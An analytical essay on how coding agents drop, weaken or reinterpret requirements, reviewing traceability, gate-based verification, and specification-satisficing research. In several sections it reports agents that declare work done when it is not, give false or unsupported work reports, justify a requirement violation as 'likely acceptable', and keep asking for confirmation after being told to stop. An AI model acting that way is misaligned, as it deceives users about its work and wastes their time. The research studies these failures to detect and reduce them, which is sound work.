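*TraceDev* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a traceability graph to guide the writing of code. Its input is a use case, which describes one interaction with a system by listing the participants, the starting and ending conditions, and the steps between. One agent tidies the wording, and others draw up a design, write the code and test it. A fifth agent, the Validator, builds the graph. A language model links each element of the use case to matching parts of the design, and a program that parses the code links the design to the code files. The Validator reports any missing links, and the designer or developer agent tries to repair them, for at most three rounds.

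Chen and colleagues use the example of changing an entry in a tourism system to argue for the graph. ChatDev, an earlier team of coding agents, wrote code that followed the use case's main sequence of events but omitted the condition that the agency must have logged in.

They compared TraceDev with ChatDev and a similar system, MetaGPT, on 125 use cases from a tourism system and a school system. A language model wrote test cases from the use cases and the original code, and the researchers kept the 2,141 that the original code passed. A model then judged whether the newly generated code contained the behaviour each test case described, which gives a "semantic coverage" rate. For the tests that passed this stage, the researchers also ran the code. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the tourism system, the results were:

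| System | Semantic coverage | Success when run |
|---|---|---|
| TraceDev | 71.7% | 53.6% |
| ChatDev | 47.3% | 23.4% |
| MetaGPT | 41.0% | 18.7% |

TraceDev also led on the school system and with DeepSeek-V3.2. Three developers who rated a sample of 20 use cases also preferred its code. But the comparison can't show how much the graph contributed, because TraceDev differs from the other systems in many ways.

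Chen and colleagues removed one agent at a time to measure what each contributed, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on the tourism system. Without the Validator, semantic coverage fell from 54.8% to 39.9%, slightly below ChatDev's 41.6% with the same model. Without the testing agent, success when run fell from 47.2% to 13.9%. These results fit the different purposes of the two kinds of link, since the graph is used to find behaviour that nobody has implemented and the tests to find code that doesn't work.

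But removing the Validator takes away both the graph and the repair rounds. A version that kept the three rounds and only asked a model to look for omissions might have recovered much of the loss, but Chen and colleagues didn't report one. DeepSeek-V3.2 also judged the semantic coverage of its own code in this comparison. The drop is good evidence that some kind of review for missing requirements helps, but weaker evidence that the graph itself does.

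The graph added to TraceDev's running time. With Gemini on the tourism system, TraceDev took 385 seconds per use case, compared with 220 for ChatDev and 169 for MetaGPT. Chen and colleagues attribute most of TraceDev's running time to the Validator. With DeepSeek, TraceDev was slightly faster than ChatDev on both the tourism and school systems, but MetaGPT was faster than both, taking about 40% less time than TraceDev on the school system.

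Chen and colleagues accept that some links will be wrong, and say that a wrong link may cause unnecessary changes. For anyone looking for dropped clauses, a worse problem is that a wrong link can hide one. The Validator searches for missing links, so it won't report a requirement that the model has wrongly linked to a vaguely related part of the design. The parser can confirm that the code contains a method with the expected name, but it can't check whether the method meets the requirement. The graph also leaves out the tests, so it has satisfy links but no verify links. The system finds requirements by the fixed fields of a use case, and Chen and colleagues say they would have to redesign that part for requirements in other formats, which would include a paragraph like the database request.

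## Clauses that are dropped when the plan is made

A clause is dropped when nothing in the plan addresses it. The plan for the database request drops two clauses, C6 (list the phone numbers that can't be converted) and C7 (create no duplicates on a second run).

Plans tend to lose clauses because they are organized differently from requests. S1 to S5 follow the customer records from the old database to the new one. A clause about something that happens to a record on the way, such as C4, fits easily into that order. C6 and C7 don't, because the list of failures is a by-product and the second run happens after the plan has ended. Exceptions are easy to forget for a similar reason, since a step usually describes the normal case. An agent can also merge several clauses into one vaguer step, or copy a name wrongly and so plan to produce something the user didn't ask for. (It can lose clauses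 after the work has begun too, but that has other causes.)

### The Mars Polar Lander

Engineers have lost requirements in the same way. NASA's Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent on 3 December 1999, and the review board's report, JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000), describes a sentence that went missing between two requirements documents. (JPL, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, managed the mission for NASA.)

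Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software was supposed to shut down the descent engines as soon as one sensor detected contact, so that the lander wouldn't tip over. But the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could set off a false signal lasting between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The system requirements said that the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant. The next sentence guarded against the false signal indirectly, by prohibiting any use of the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres.

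The engineers who wrote the software specification carried over every requirement in that group except the prohibition. The finished software read the sensors from early on, recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, and never cleared the record. At 40 metres it began to act on that record. If the unfolding legs had already registered as a touchdown, the engines would have stopped immediately, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

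The unit tests didn't cover the requirement either, because engineers wrote them to verify the software specification, which didn't contain it. The requirement was also missing from the list for system testing. A test engineer later found the fault by accident on the lander for the 2001 mission. He pressed the button that simulates touchdown too early and let go, and the engines later shut down before landing.

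The board's report includes a diagram that sets the system requirements beside the software requirements, with an X where the software requirements leave out a sentence. Comparing the documents this way is forward tracing, and someone could have done it before launch because it needs only those two documents.

Even if designers had read the sentence, they might not have tested for false signals, because it didn't mention them. Engineers also ran a leg test with the touchdown software in June 1998, but the sensors were wired wrongly, and nobody repeated the test after correcting the wiring. The cause of the loss is also uncertain. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, which SpaceNews published, describes the evidence for an early engine shutdown as compelling but notes that no flight data confirm it.

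### How often coding agents break explicit instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how common the problem is with AI agents. The researchers collected 20,574 real sessions of developers working with coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second pass removed the episodes that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118.

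The agent had violated an explicit constraint in 38.33% of these episodes (about 6,200), making this the most common of the seven kinds of failure that Tang and colleagues identified. The percentage is a share of complaints, not of all sessions. It was higher for command-line agents (49.49%), to which developers tend to delegate broader tasks, than for agents built into a code editor (32.26%). Between February 2025 and April 2026, complaints of all kinds became less frequent per message, but constraint violations made up a growing share of them.

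GPT-5.4 also labeled the causes. In 36.49% of all episodes, the agent had clearly received an instruction and failed to follow it, while only 4.30% involved losing track of earlier context. Forgetting during a long conversation therefore seems to be a minor cause. But the first label is used when no more specific cause explains the case, and the model's cause labels matched those of human experts in only 72% of a sample. The labels also don't distinguish an agent that left a constraint out of its plan from one that planned for it and then failed, so the share of dropped clauses is unknown.

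These figures count only problems that a developer noticed and complained about. Where a log records how an episode was resolved, the agent corrected itself without an objection in only 2.99% of cases. The agent's own report may not reveal the problem either. Of the episodes in which an agent misreported its work, 27.56% also involved a constraint violation, where the agent reported that a condition was met when it visibly wasn't. A user who leaves an agent to work alone needs another way to detect violations.

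### Goal-Autopilot and its theorem

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) proposes a system for agents that work unsupervised. A language model first turns the user's goal into a sequence of states, which correspond roughly to plan steps. Each state has a gate, which is a command the system can run that either passes or fails. For a state that creates `counter.py`, the gate might test whether the file exists.

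A scheduler then starts a new agent session at regular intervals. Each session reads the saved record of the job, does one unit of work, runs the current gate and saves the result. The job moves to the next state only if the gate passed, so the agent can't declare the job done just because it is confident. If a gate keeps failing, the system stops and records that it could not finish, which Deng calls an honest stall.

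Deng defines a false success as a run that ends in "done" although the goal isn't met, and proves that none can occur under three assumptions:

- **A1, gate soundness:** if a gate's command passes, the condition that the gate is meant to test really holds.
- **A2, floor enforcement:** a run can reach "done" only if every gate along the way has actually run and passed.
- **A3, plan coverage:** the conditions of all those gates together imply the goal.

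If g₁ to gₙ are the conditions and G is the goal, A3 is

> (g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⇒ G

Suppose a run has ended in "done". Every gate on its path ran and passed (A2), so the condition behind each gate holds (A1). Together, those conditions imply the goal (A3), so the goal is met.

This argument closely resembles the earlier one from a full traceability matrix, with A3 in place of the complete clause list. In the matrix argument, however, all the checks run on the final result, whereas each gate here runs at the end of its own state. A gate could confirm that the old database is unchanged, and a later state could then change it. The proof depends on every condition still being true at the end, so the system would need to rerun the gates before declaring the job done, or have some reason to think that later work can't undo earlier work.

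The assumptions also differ in what happens when they fail. A gate that is too strict can only cause a stall, which delays the run but doesn't mislead anyone, while a missing gate can cause a false success. If K1 and K2 were the gates for the database plan, the run could end in "done" without the list in C6 or the protection against duplicates in C7. That wouldn't refute the theorem, because A3 would be false. The theorem assumes that the plan drops no clause that matters, so it doesn't protect against dropped clauses.

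Deng accepts that A3 is the assumption to worry about, and treats A1 and A2 as properties of the program that ordinary unit tests can confirm. That is reasonable for A2, since a test can check whether the program refuses to finish without a passing gate. It is not reasonable for A1, because a model writes the gates. If many processes must be able to use a counter at once, the model might write a gate that calls the counter only once. The program would run this gate correctly and record a pass even if the counter were unsafe. Defining each gate's condition as whatever its command tests would make A1 true automatically, but it would move all the doubt to A3.

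Tests can be faulty in this way even after some screening. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, builds coding tasks automatically from real code changes and keeps a test only if it fails on the old code and passes on the corrected code. The team's paper *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that some of the tests it kept still checked behaviour unrelated to the written task, or expected a typo in the output. A model that reviewed the tasks was also worse at spotting these mismatches than at spotting unclear instructions.

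### Plans that lost clauses

Deng first tried the system on small Python tasks, with hidden tests to judge the results. The two strongest models solved all seven tasks with or without it, so there was nothing to catch. The weakest of five models, which the paper labels W1, reported three false successes in seven tasks. In each case the plan had departed from the request:

| Task | What the request asked for | What the plan contained |
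|---|---|---|
| hello-cli | `hello.py` and a test file, `test_hello.py` | `hellopy.py`, with gates for whether it exists, is executable and runs, but no test file |
| safe-eval-arith | `safearith.py`, with a function that evaluates arithmetic and rejects attacks, and tests | `safearithpy.py`, with a function that adds two whole numbers |
| url-dedup | `urldedup.py`, with a function that removes duplicate web addresses even if they differ in details such as capital letters or a final slash | `urldeduppy.py`, with a function that removes only exact repeats |

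The agent did what each plan specified, and every gate passed. The wrong file names are the most obvious error, because anyone looking for `hello.py` would soon notice it was missing. The other losses are harder to see. For example, a user who renamed `urldeduppy.py` would have a program that runs without error but leaves many of the duplicates in place.

The same model did much better without a plan. Deng also ran it in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent works directly from the request and decides when to stop. It solved six of the seven tasks this way and wrote no Python files in the other, compared with two solved using Goal-Autopilot. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the model could understand most of these requests and lost the clauses when it wrote the plan.

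Two kinds of error appear in these plans. Deng calls the first filename hallucination and the second requirement compression, in which several clauses collapse into one. The paper's clearest example of compression is a function that joins a folder name and a file name without letting the result point outside the folder. The request required the function to reject five things:

- "..", which means the parent folder
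- absolute paths, which ignore the starting folder
- symbolic links, which redirect to another location
- drive letters
- NUL bytes, invisible characters that can cut a name short

These are five separate clauses because a function could accept any one of them and reject the other four. The plan replaced them with a single gate that required the function to raise a `ValueError`, Python's usual error for an unacceptable value. The agent satisfied that gate with a one-line check.

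The paper's main text uses this example to help explain the three false successes, but its appendix identifies those as the three in the table. The five rules come from safe-path-join, a task that isn't in the table. The example illustrates well how compression works, but the paper doesn't document a false success that resulted from it.

### The two auditors

Because of these failures, Deng added an audit between planning and work. It has two stages, and if either rejects the plan, the run stops before the agent does anything.

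The first stage, the static auditor, is a short program that searches the text of the plan without using a model. The code in the appendix applies three rules:

1. Every Python file name in the request must appear in the plan.
2. If the request mentions tests, the plan must mention tests.
3. If the request contains a word such as "reject", "raises" or "attack", the plan must contain at least one word from a similar list, which includes "raises" and "ValueError".

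This program rejected all three faulty plans, reporting a missing file name each time, so the results don't show that it can detect compression. The third rule suggests that it can't, because a plan with one `ValueError` gate contains the required word whether the request had one rejection rule or five. The main text describes a stricter rule that requires a separate matching gate for each rejection clause, but the code doesn't implement it. The code also searches the state descriptions, so a plan could pass by mentioning rejection in a description, without any gate to test for it.

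This program would be useless for the database request, which names no Python file and contains none of the words that trigger the other two rules. Any plan would pass, including S1 to S5 and an empty plan.

The second stage is a language model that reads the request and the plan and checks whether the plan refers to every concrete requirement in the request. It can't run code or open files, and the system treats any malformed answer as a rejection. It rejected the same three plans as the first stage but gave fuller reasons. For url-dedup, it listed the missing rules about capital letters, final slashes, fragments and the order of the results. When Deng ran all seven tasks again with W1, the static auditor blocked six plans and the model blocked all seven. The plan that only the model blocked had the right file name but no gate to test whether a counter was safe for simultaneous use.

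The reviewing model is therefore the stage that can detect compression, and a pilot of 35 runs gives some evidence that it does. It blocked the safe-path-join plans of three of the four stronger models and the url-dedup plans of two. According to Deng, it had correctly detected that the gates didn't cover every rejection rule. So stronger models compress requirements too. But the paper bases its guarantee on the static auditor and describes the reviewing model as a supplement, so the guarantee doesn't cover compression.

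In that pilot, the audit blocked 7 of the 35 runs even though, by Deng's account, the agent would have produced code that passed the hidden tests. An agent can satisfy a clause that its plan omits because the saved record includes the original request. But no gate would have confirmed that the agent had satisfied the clause, and a user couldn't have told in which runs it had.

Stopping the run is wasteful when the auditor has already identified the gap. The auditor could instead send its reason for rejecting the plan back to the planner, much as TraceDev's Validator returns missing links to its designer and developer agents for repair. For the database plan, a message that no step covers C6 would probably be enough for the planner to add one.

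### The comparison of 3,150 runs

Deng then compared Goal-Autopilot, with both auditors on, against two other designs. Reflexion has an agent reflect on its failed attempts and try again. StateFlow guides the agent through a sequence of states but lets it finish without a passing gate. Each system attempted 70 tasks with three models, five times per model, for 1,050 runs per system and 3,150 in total. Twenty of the tasks were small functions with known traps, and the other 50 came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems in open-source software. The time limit was ten minutes.

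| | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported done, correct | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Reported done, wrong | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Correct, but not reported done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Stalled | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| False successes as a share of all runs | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| False successes as a share of "done" reports | 11% | 48% | 47% |

(The paper gives 85 correct runs for Goal-Autopilot, but its row then adds up to 1,055. Its stated success rate on the trap tasks implies 80, which makes the total right.)

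The paper's headline figures are shares of all runs, so an agent that refused every task would score 0%. The last row is therefore more useful to someone who has just received a "done" report, because it gives the share of those reports that are wrong. Goal-Autopilot still does much better on that measure, with about one report in nine wrong, compared with nearly half for the other two systems.

The improvement had a serious drawback. Goal-Autopilot solved none of the SWE-bench Lite tasks, and all five of its "done" reports on them were wrong. Of its 928 stalls, 866 occurred because the audit rejected the plan before any work began. Only 183 of the stalls were on trap tasks, so the audit must have stopped at least 683 of the 750 SWE-bench Lite runs. Deng concludes that the system "genuinely cannot solve" these problems with the given models and time limit, but at least nine in ten runs ended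 before the system attempted a solution.

The file name rule may explain many of these rejections. Descriptions of software problems often include an error message that lists every file the program was using when it failed. The static auditor requires the plan to include all the Python files listed, though a file in an error message usually isn't a requirement. If so, the auditor was treating ordinary words in the request as clauses, but this is only a guess because the paper doesn't break the rejections down by rule.

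Deng attributes the difference between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow to the gates, because StateFlow has the same kind of states and the same time limit but doesn't enforce gates. But StateFlow also lacks the auditors, which stopped 82% of Goal-Autopilot's runs. An agent that never starts can't report a false success, so the auditors could account for most of the difference. On the trap tasks, where Goal-Autopilot finished more of its work, its false-success rate was 1.67% and StateFlow's was 3.33%, a gap that could be due to chance.

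The results by model have the same problem. All ten of Goal-Autopilot's false successes came from F2, the strongest of the three models, while the two weaker models had none in 700 runs. Deng says the weaker models couldn't write code plausible enough to pass the audit. But the audit checks plans before any code exists, so a simpler explanation is that the audit rejected most of their plans. The paper is also inconsistent about which model acted as the judge. One passage names F2, and another describes a smaller open model independent of the planner. If the judge was F2, every false success came from a run in which F2 had approved its own plan.

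The count of ten false successes may be slightly low. A breakdown of the stalls includes three runs that the agent had recorded as done but that then failed the hidden tests. These appear to meet the paper's definition of a false success, and counting them would raise the rate from 0.95% to 1.24%.

Deng also reports an earlier and much larger error. In the first version of the comparison, Reflexion and StateFlow had false success rates of 100% because the command that launched them contained an invalid option, so no model had run. Their scripts still exited without an error, and the program that ran the comparison counted a clean exit as a claim of success. K1 in the database plan relies on the same assumption. Deng noticed the error because the result was too extreme to believe, then corrected it and repeated all 2,100 runs.

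Separating the effect of the gates from that of the auditors would require running Goal-Autopilot without its auditors and StateFlow with them on the same tasks. The closest existing evidence is the small test with W1, which had two correct results and three false successes in seven tasks with gates and no auditor. Adding the static auditor eliminated the false successes but also the two correct results.

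## Clauses that are weakened or reinterpreted

A plan can include a step for a clause and still get the clause wrong. S1 in the database plan is about C2 (include every record), but it reads only the active customers. Looking for empty rows in the matrix won't reveal this error, because C2's row contains S1. Someone has to compare what the user asked for with what the plan would deliver.

### The entailment test

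Let r be the clause and p the plan's promise, meaning what the plan commits the agent to deliver for that clause. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Testing r and p in both directions gives four possible outcomes:

| Clause (r) | The plan's promise (p) | Does p entail r? | Does r entail p? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5: leave unconvertible numbers as they are | Copy those numbers unedited | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
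| C8: give counts from both databases | Give both counts, plus a breakdown by account status | Yes | No | Strengthened |
| C2: include every record | Copy the active customers | No | Yes | Weakened |
| C4: put phone numbers into international format | Put +1 before every number | No | No | Reinterpreted |

An agent that copies every customer has copied the active ones, so for C2 r entails p. The reverse fails because the agent could copy all the active customers and leave out every closed account. For C4 both directions fail. A London number written as +44 20 7946 0958 satisfies the clause and breaks the promise, while +1 020 7946 0958 does the opposite. (The promise would also turn "ask for Jim, ext. 4" into "+1 ask for Jim, ext. 4", which violates C5.)

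*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes a faithful specification as one that allows exactly the behaviours the requirement allows. By that standard, a weakened promise allows everything the clause allows plus some wrong results, while a reinterpreted promise allows some wrong results and rules out some right ones.

Entailment also depends on facts about the environment, as in Jackson's lift example. If every number in the old database is a ten-digit North American number without a country code, adding +1 is exactly what C4 requires. The agent can check the format with one query and should record the result beside the link.

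The outcome also depends on the wording of p. If the plan said "copy *only* the active customers", r would no longer entail p, and the clause would be reinterpreted rather than weakened. The distinction matters little to users because in both cases p fails to entail r, so the agent can keep its promise and still violate the clause.

*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) explains when entailment in one direction is enough. It studies how to translate written security rules, such as "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated," into logic. Whoever runs the service has to enforce a formula that entails the rule, or violations will get through. A customer who relies on the rule needs a formula that the rule entails, since anything stronger would assume too much. An agent carrying out a request is in the same position as whoever runs the service, so a strengthened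 promise is normally acceptable. However, it can still break another clause. For example, "Never connect to the old database" entails C3 but makes C1 impossible.

### Writing the promise beside the clause

A tick in a matrix records that a step covers C2 or C4 but leaves out p, so the agent could tick both rows of the table above without anyone seeing what it had promised. If the matrix quotes r and puts p next to it, a reader can look for a result that would make p true and r false, and reject the link if they find even one.

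It helps to ask about the specific difference between a clause and the plan's version of it. Acar and Goldweber's method collects several candidate formulas for a rule and uses a solver, a program that decides questions of logic, to order them by strength. A language model then judges whether the extra cases that a weaker candidate allows would still satisfy the rule. In 20 cases that experts reviewed, the method never chose a formula too weak to enforce the rule. When the same model judged each candidate as a whole, it made an unsafe choice in 25% of the cases and rejected every candidate in another 30%. The sample is small, and the method made at least three unsafe choices among 152 further rules. But checks on an agent's plan can easily use the same narrow kind of question. "The plan leaves out closed accounts. Does the request allow that?" is probably easier to answer correctly than "Does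 the plan cover C2?"

The agent, or whoever fills in p, should describe the plan without looking at the clause. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this on formal specifications, which are statements precise enough for a program to check code against. One model describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and a second compares that description with the requirement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the specification keeps everything except the *last* element. The first model's description makes this reinterpretation obvious.

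Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging two rates, the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. Across four formal languages, their two-step method scored between 87.9% and 93.1%. A single model that saw both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or up to 88.9% when it also had the two-step method's list of harmless rewrites and common errors. Most of the two-step method's gain over the single model with the list came from rejecting fewer faithful specifications. In one language, Lean, the two-step method caught fewer of the unfaithful ones, 88.4% compared with 95.9%.

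In a separate test, the method caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful specifications when the describing model could see the requirement. Seeing the requirement apparently biases the description toward it. An agent that fills in p with the user's sentence in view may hide a weakened clause in the same way, for example by writing "copy all customer records" beside a step that reads only the active ones.

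Waiting for the agent's final report is a poor way to find weakened clauses. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls, but the code used a "Load more" button. In another case, an agent weakened a requirement that new, rebuilt and recovered database tables all have the same indexes. Its code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys already had a certain form, but it reported "All tasks complete" after two index tests passed.

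Agents also often misread what the user meant. Tang and colleagues found that the agent had misread the developer's intent in 26.95% of the episodes in the sessions they studied. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean infinite scroll when the developer wanted separate pages. The model that labeled the causes attributed 44.10% of these misreadings to a gap or ambiguity in the developer's instructions, so the wording may have been clear in many of the others.

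### Specification satisficing

Agents sometimes weaken a clause after considering a way to satisfy it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. Their definition has three conditions:

1. The agent considers a choice that meets the requirement as the task states it.
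2. The agent commits to another choice that doesn't meet it.
3. The agent accepts the second choice, because that choice meets the requirement under the agent's own premises.

At least one of those premises doesn't follow from the task. In Jackson's notation, the agent has added a convenient assumption to E and then deduced R correctly.

The definition excludes an agent that never thinks of the right option. If the agent puts +1 in front of every number because foreign customers never occurred to it, it has reinterpreted C4 without satisficing. Wang and Zhang also distinguish satisficing from specification gaming. An agent that games a task exploits a signal it can observe, such as a test result, while a satisficing agent can't see whether its choice is correct and merely finds it acceptable.

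The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into objects with typed fields. The task was to let the library keep the fields that convert when others fail. A method called `refine` would then accept new data and fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones that had already converted.

The agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which is what the task requires. But under that design, a failed field with no new value would lose its original error message. To keep the message, which the task didn't ask for, the agent switched to merging the new data with the whole original input. This lets new data overwrite fields that were already correct. In its reasoning, the agent called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and took preserving a field to mean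 only keeping it in the result. The finished code failed 2 of the 69 tests, so the whole task counted as failed.

Wang and Zhang sort the reasons for such choices into four types. The examples here apply them to the database request:

| Reason | What the agent concludes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | The requirement can mean something else, which the choice satisfies | "The script's error log is a kind of report" (C6) |
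| Narrowed scope | Some of the cases it covers won't come up | "All the customers are in North America" (C4) |
| Lowered standard | A weaker version is good enough | "An estimated row count will do" (C8) |
| Perceived conflict | It clashes with another requirement, so one has to give way | "Copying a customer who is already listed twice would create a duplicate" (C2 and C7) |

These are types of *reason*, whereas the entailment test classifies *outcomes*, and the type of reason doesn't determine the outcome. The agent's reading of "preserving" was an intended reinterpretation, but it weakened the clause, since a field that keeps its value must remain in the result. Narrowing the scope can also lead to either outcome. "All the customers are in North America" reinterprets C4, while "nobody will need the closed accounts" weakens C2. An auditor therefore needs both entries, so that the user can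 see from the outcome what is wrong with the plan and use the reason to help decide whether to accept it.

### Why self-review misses it

An obvious remedy is to make the agent check its work against a list of requirements. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. A model answers a request and lists the constraints in it, a critic checks the finished answer against each constraint, and the model revises whatever the critic rejects.

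They tested it with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on 302 real requests to AI assistants. The baseline was the same model with an added instruction to follow all the constraints.

| Who listed the constraints | Who checked the answer | Requests fully satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 76.8% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% |
| GPT-4, with human review of the list | Mistral | 78.5% |
| Mistral | Mistral, after training on GPT-4-Turbo's judgements | 80.5% |
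| GPT-4, with human review of the list | GPT-4-Turbo | 93.7% |

A better list helped a little, and a better critic helped much more. The last figure is an upper bound, because GPT-4-Turbo also scored the final answers. Mistral 7B is far weaker than current models, but other work supports the same conclusion. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models judge an action as more correct when they believe they took it themselves, and the effect is strongest for actions they have just generated.

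Satisficing makes self-review even harder because the agent reviews its choice using the same premise that made the choice acceptable. Once it has decided that "preserving" means "still present", it will approve the merged design. Similarly, in a trace, an agent that has settled on +1 as the international format will tick S2 for C4, and it could fill every row of the matrix this way without misreporting its beliefs. This is one argument for review by a different model, although a reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning could adopt the same premise.

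### SATISFIX

Wang and Zhang's remedy, SATISFIX, prompts the agent to report its loose readings without judging whether they are mistakes. It runs once, just before the agent writes code, and has two stages.

In the first stage, the agent receives a message purportedly from the task's maintainers, who wrote the description and may revise it. As their adviser, the agent is asked to list each requirement it concluded it could handle differently from what the task states, along with its choice and its reason. This role gives the agent a reason to report even choices it thinks are fine, which it would not have as the developer. In the cattrs task, the agent called the requirement ambiguous and reported that its design violated a strict reading of it.

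In the second stage, SATISFIX tells the agent that the message didn't come from the maintainers, apologizes, and says that the task hasn't changed. The agent then lists alternatives to each reported choice and plans how to check them against the task, but decides nothing yet. A final message tells it to run those checks, decide, and finish the work. In the cattrs task, the agent returned to applying new data only to the failed fields. It also found a way to keep the original error messages, and its code passed all 69 tests.

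Wang and Zhang compared SATISFIX with three self-correction methods on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna and four runs per method, the average results were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Standard deviation between runs | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 44.25% | 2.98 | $0.64 |
| DeCRIM | 44.25% | 2.61 | $0.65 |
| Self-Refine (general feedback on its own work) | 46.24% | 3.98 | $2.02 |
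| ProgCo (runs a checking program it wrote) | 46.24% | 1.82 | $0.81 |
| SATISFIX | 50.22% | 2.64 | $0.90 |

DeCRIM is the closest of these to an agent auditing its own trace, and it did not change the average. It used almost the same number of steps and tokens as the agent alone, which suggests that its checks rarely led to more work.

SATISFIX produced 27 more successes in 452 attempts. That gain is about three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but SATISFIX's lead over Self-Refine is less than two standard errors. SATISFIX also raised the success rates of DeepSeek V4 Flash (53.32% to 57.08%) and Qwen3.8-27B (42.26% to 47.79%). On the 51 hard tasks of a second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, all five models that Wang and Zhang tested improved, though GPT-5.6-Luna gained only three tasks.

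Wang and Zhang also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full method solved 49.6% of the tasks in its first run. It solved 47.8% without the second stage, and 43.4% when they asked for loose readings directly, without the adviser role. The agent alone also solved 43.4%. They conclude that the role accounts for most of the gain. That may be right, but these are single runs, and the drop from 49.6% to 43.4% is seven tasks, which is not much more than separate runs of the same method can differ by.

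### What the agents reported

With GPT-5.6-Luna, the first stage produced 90 reports of satisficing across 61 of the 113 tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it produced 227 across 105 tasks. The most common reason was intended reinterpretation for GPT-5.6-Luna (36 reports) and narrowed scope for DeepSeek V4 Flash (95 reports).

These counts reflect what the agents reported, not how many requirements were violated. Two other AI agents classified the reports without checking the final code, and they included cases where the reporting agent was still undecided. A researcher checked only the cases where the two classifiers disagreed, so errors that both made would remain. Asking the question may also have produced some of the reports, since an agent that has to advise on a task description can probably find something in it to reinterpret.

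GPT-5.6-Luna reconsidered all 90 choices, which came from 61 tasks. As one would expect, most of the gain was on those tasks, where SATISFIX solved 55.7%, compared with 47.1% for the agent alone. On the other 52 tasks, SATISFIX solved 42.3% and the agent alone solved 40.9%.

Reopening many choices at once may make results worse. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, SATISFIX did better than the agent alone on tasks with one or two reconsidered choices (67.6% against 51.1%), but worse on the 36 tasks with three or more (44.4% against 54.2%). Wang and Zhang suggest that reconsidering many choices together helped less because the agent had already built its plan on them. The agent may also have abandoned some original readings that were right. The second gap is only three or four tasks, so it may be chance, but a user who receives a long list of loose readings might do well to settle the most important ones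 first.

Another drawback is that the statement about who is asking is false. Wang and Zhang didn't measure whether it changes how the agent treats later messages, and withdrawing it doesn't rule that out. For many requests, the statement could be true. The person who wrote the database request can revise it, so they could honestly ask the agent where the wording would need to change to match its plan. The experiments don't show whether that would work as well, but it would avoid deceiving the agent.

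### When a looser reading is right

Sometimes the user wants the looser reading. "Every record" may include test entries that staff made years ago and the user has forgotten. A perceived conflict may also be real, as it would be if the user had asked the agent to mark each copied record in the old database too.

If one reading is stricter than the other, the agent can often satisfy both by following the stricter one. For C2, that means copying the test entries, which the user can delete later. This works less well if following the stricter reading takes a lot of resources or is hard to undo.

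When readings of a clause conflict, the agent should ask about a case where they differ. Acar and Goldweber's method produces a formula that describes exactly those cases, which they point out are what a clarifying question has to settle. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) finds such cases by having a model translate each requirement into logic five times. If the translations aren't equivalent, the system flags the requirement as ambiguous and uses the cases where they differ to guide the clarification. Five translations that agree could still share a mistake. For C4, "Forty customers seem to have British numbers. Should those start with +44?" is a much better question than "Is it all right to use +1?", because the user can see what depends on the answer.

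Questions take up the user's time, and Tang and colleagues found agents that kept asking for confirmation after developers had told them to stop. If the user is away, the agent can convert the numbers that are treated the same under both readings and hold back the British ones until it gets an answer.

Either way, the agent has to tell the user explicitly about the looser reading, since users can't count on finding it in ordinary progress reports. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) compared answers to the same questions about the state of 37 tasks, based on either the agent's full working record or only its messages to the user. The score was 92.7% with the full record and 52.0% with the messages alone. In the matrix, the agent should therefore leave r in the user's words, write its own reading as p, and give its reason. The user can then accept p and change the clause. Until then,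 the clause still counts as weakened or reinterpreted, even if the agent has correctly guessed what the user would say.

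## Requirements the request does not state

The billing software can't read the new database, but the agent's matrix couldn't show this, even with valid links in all eight rows and every check passed. The user never wrote that the software had to read the database, so that requirement has no row. Tracing starts from the words of a request, so at best it shows that the work meets the requirements the user stated.

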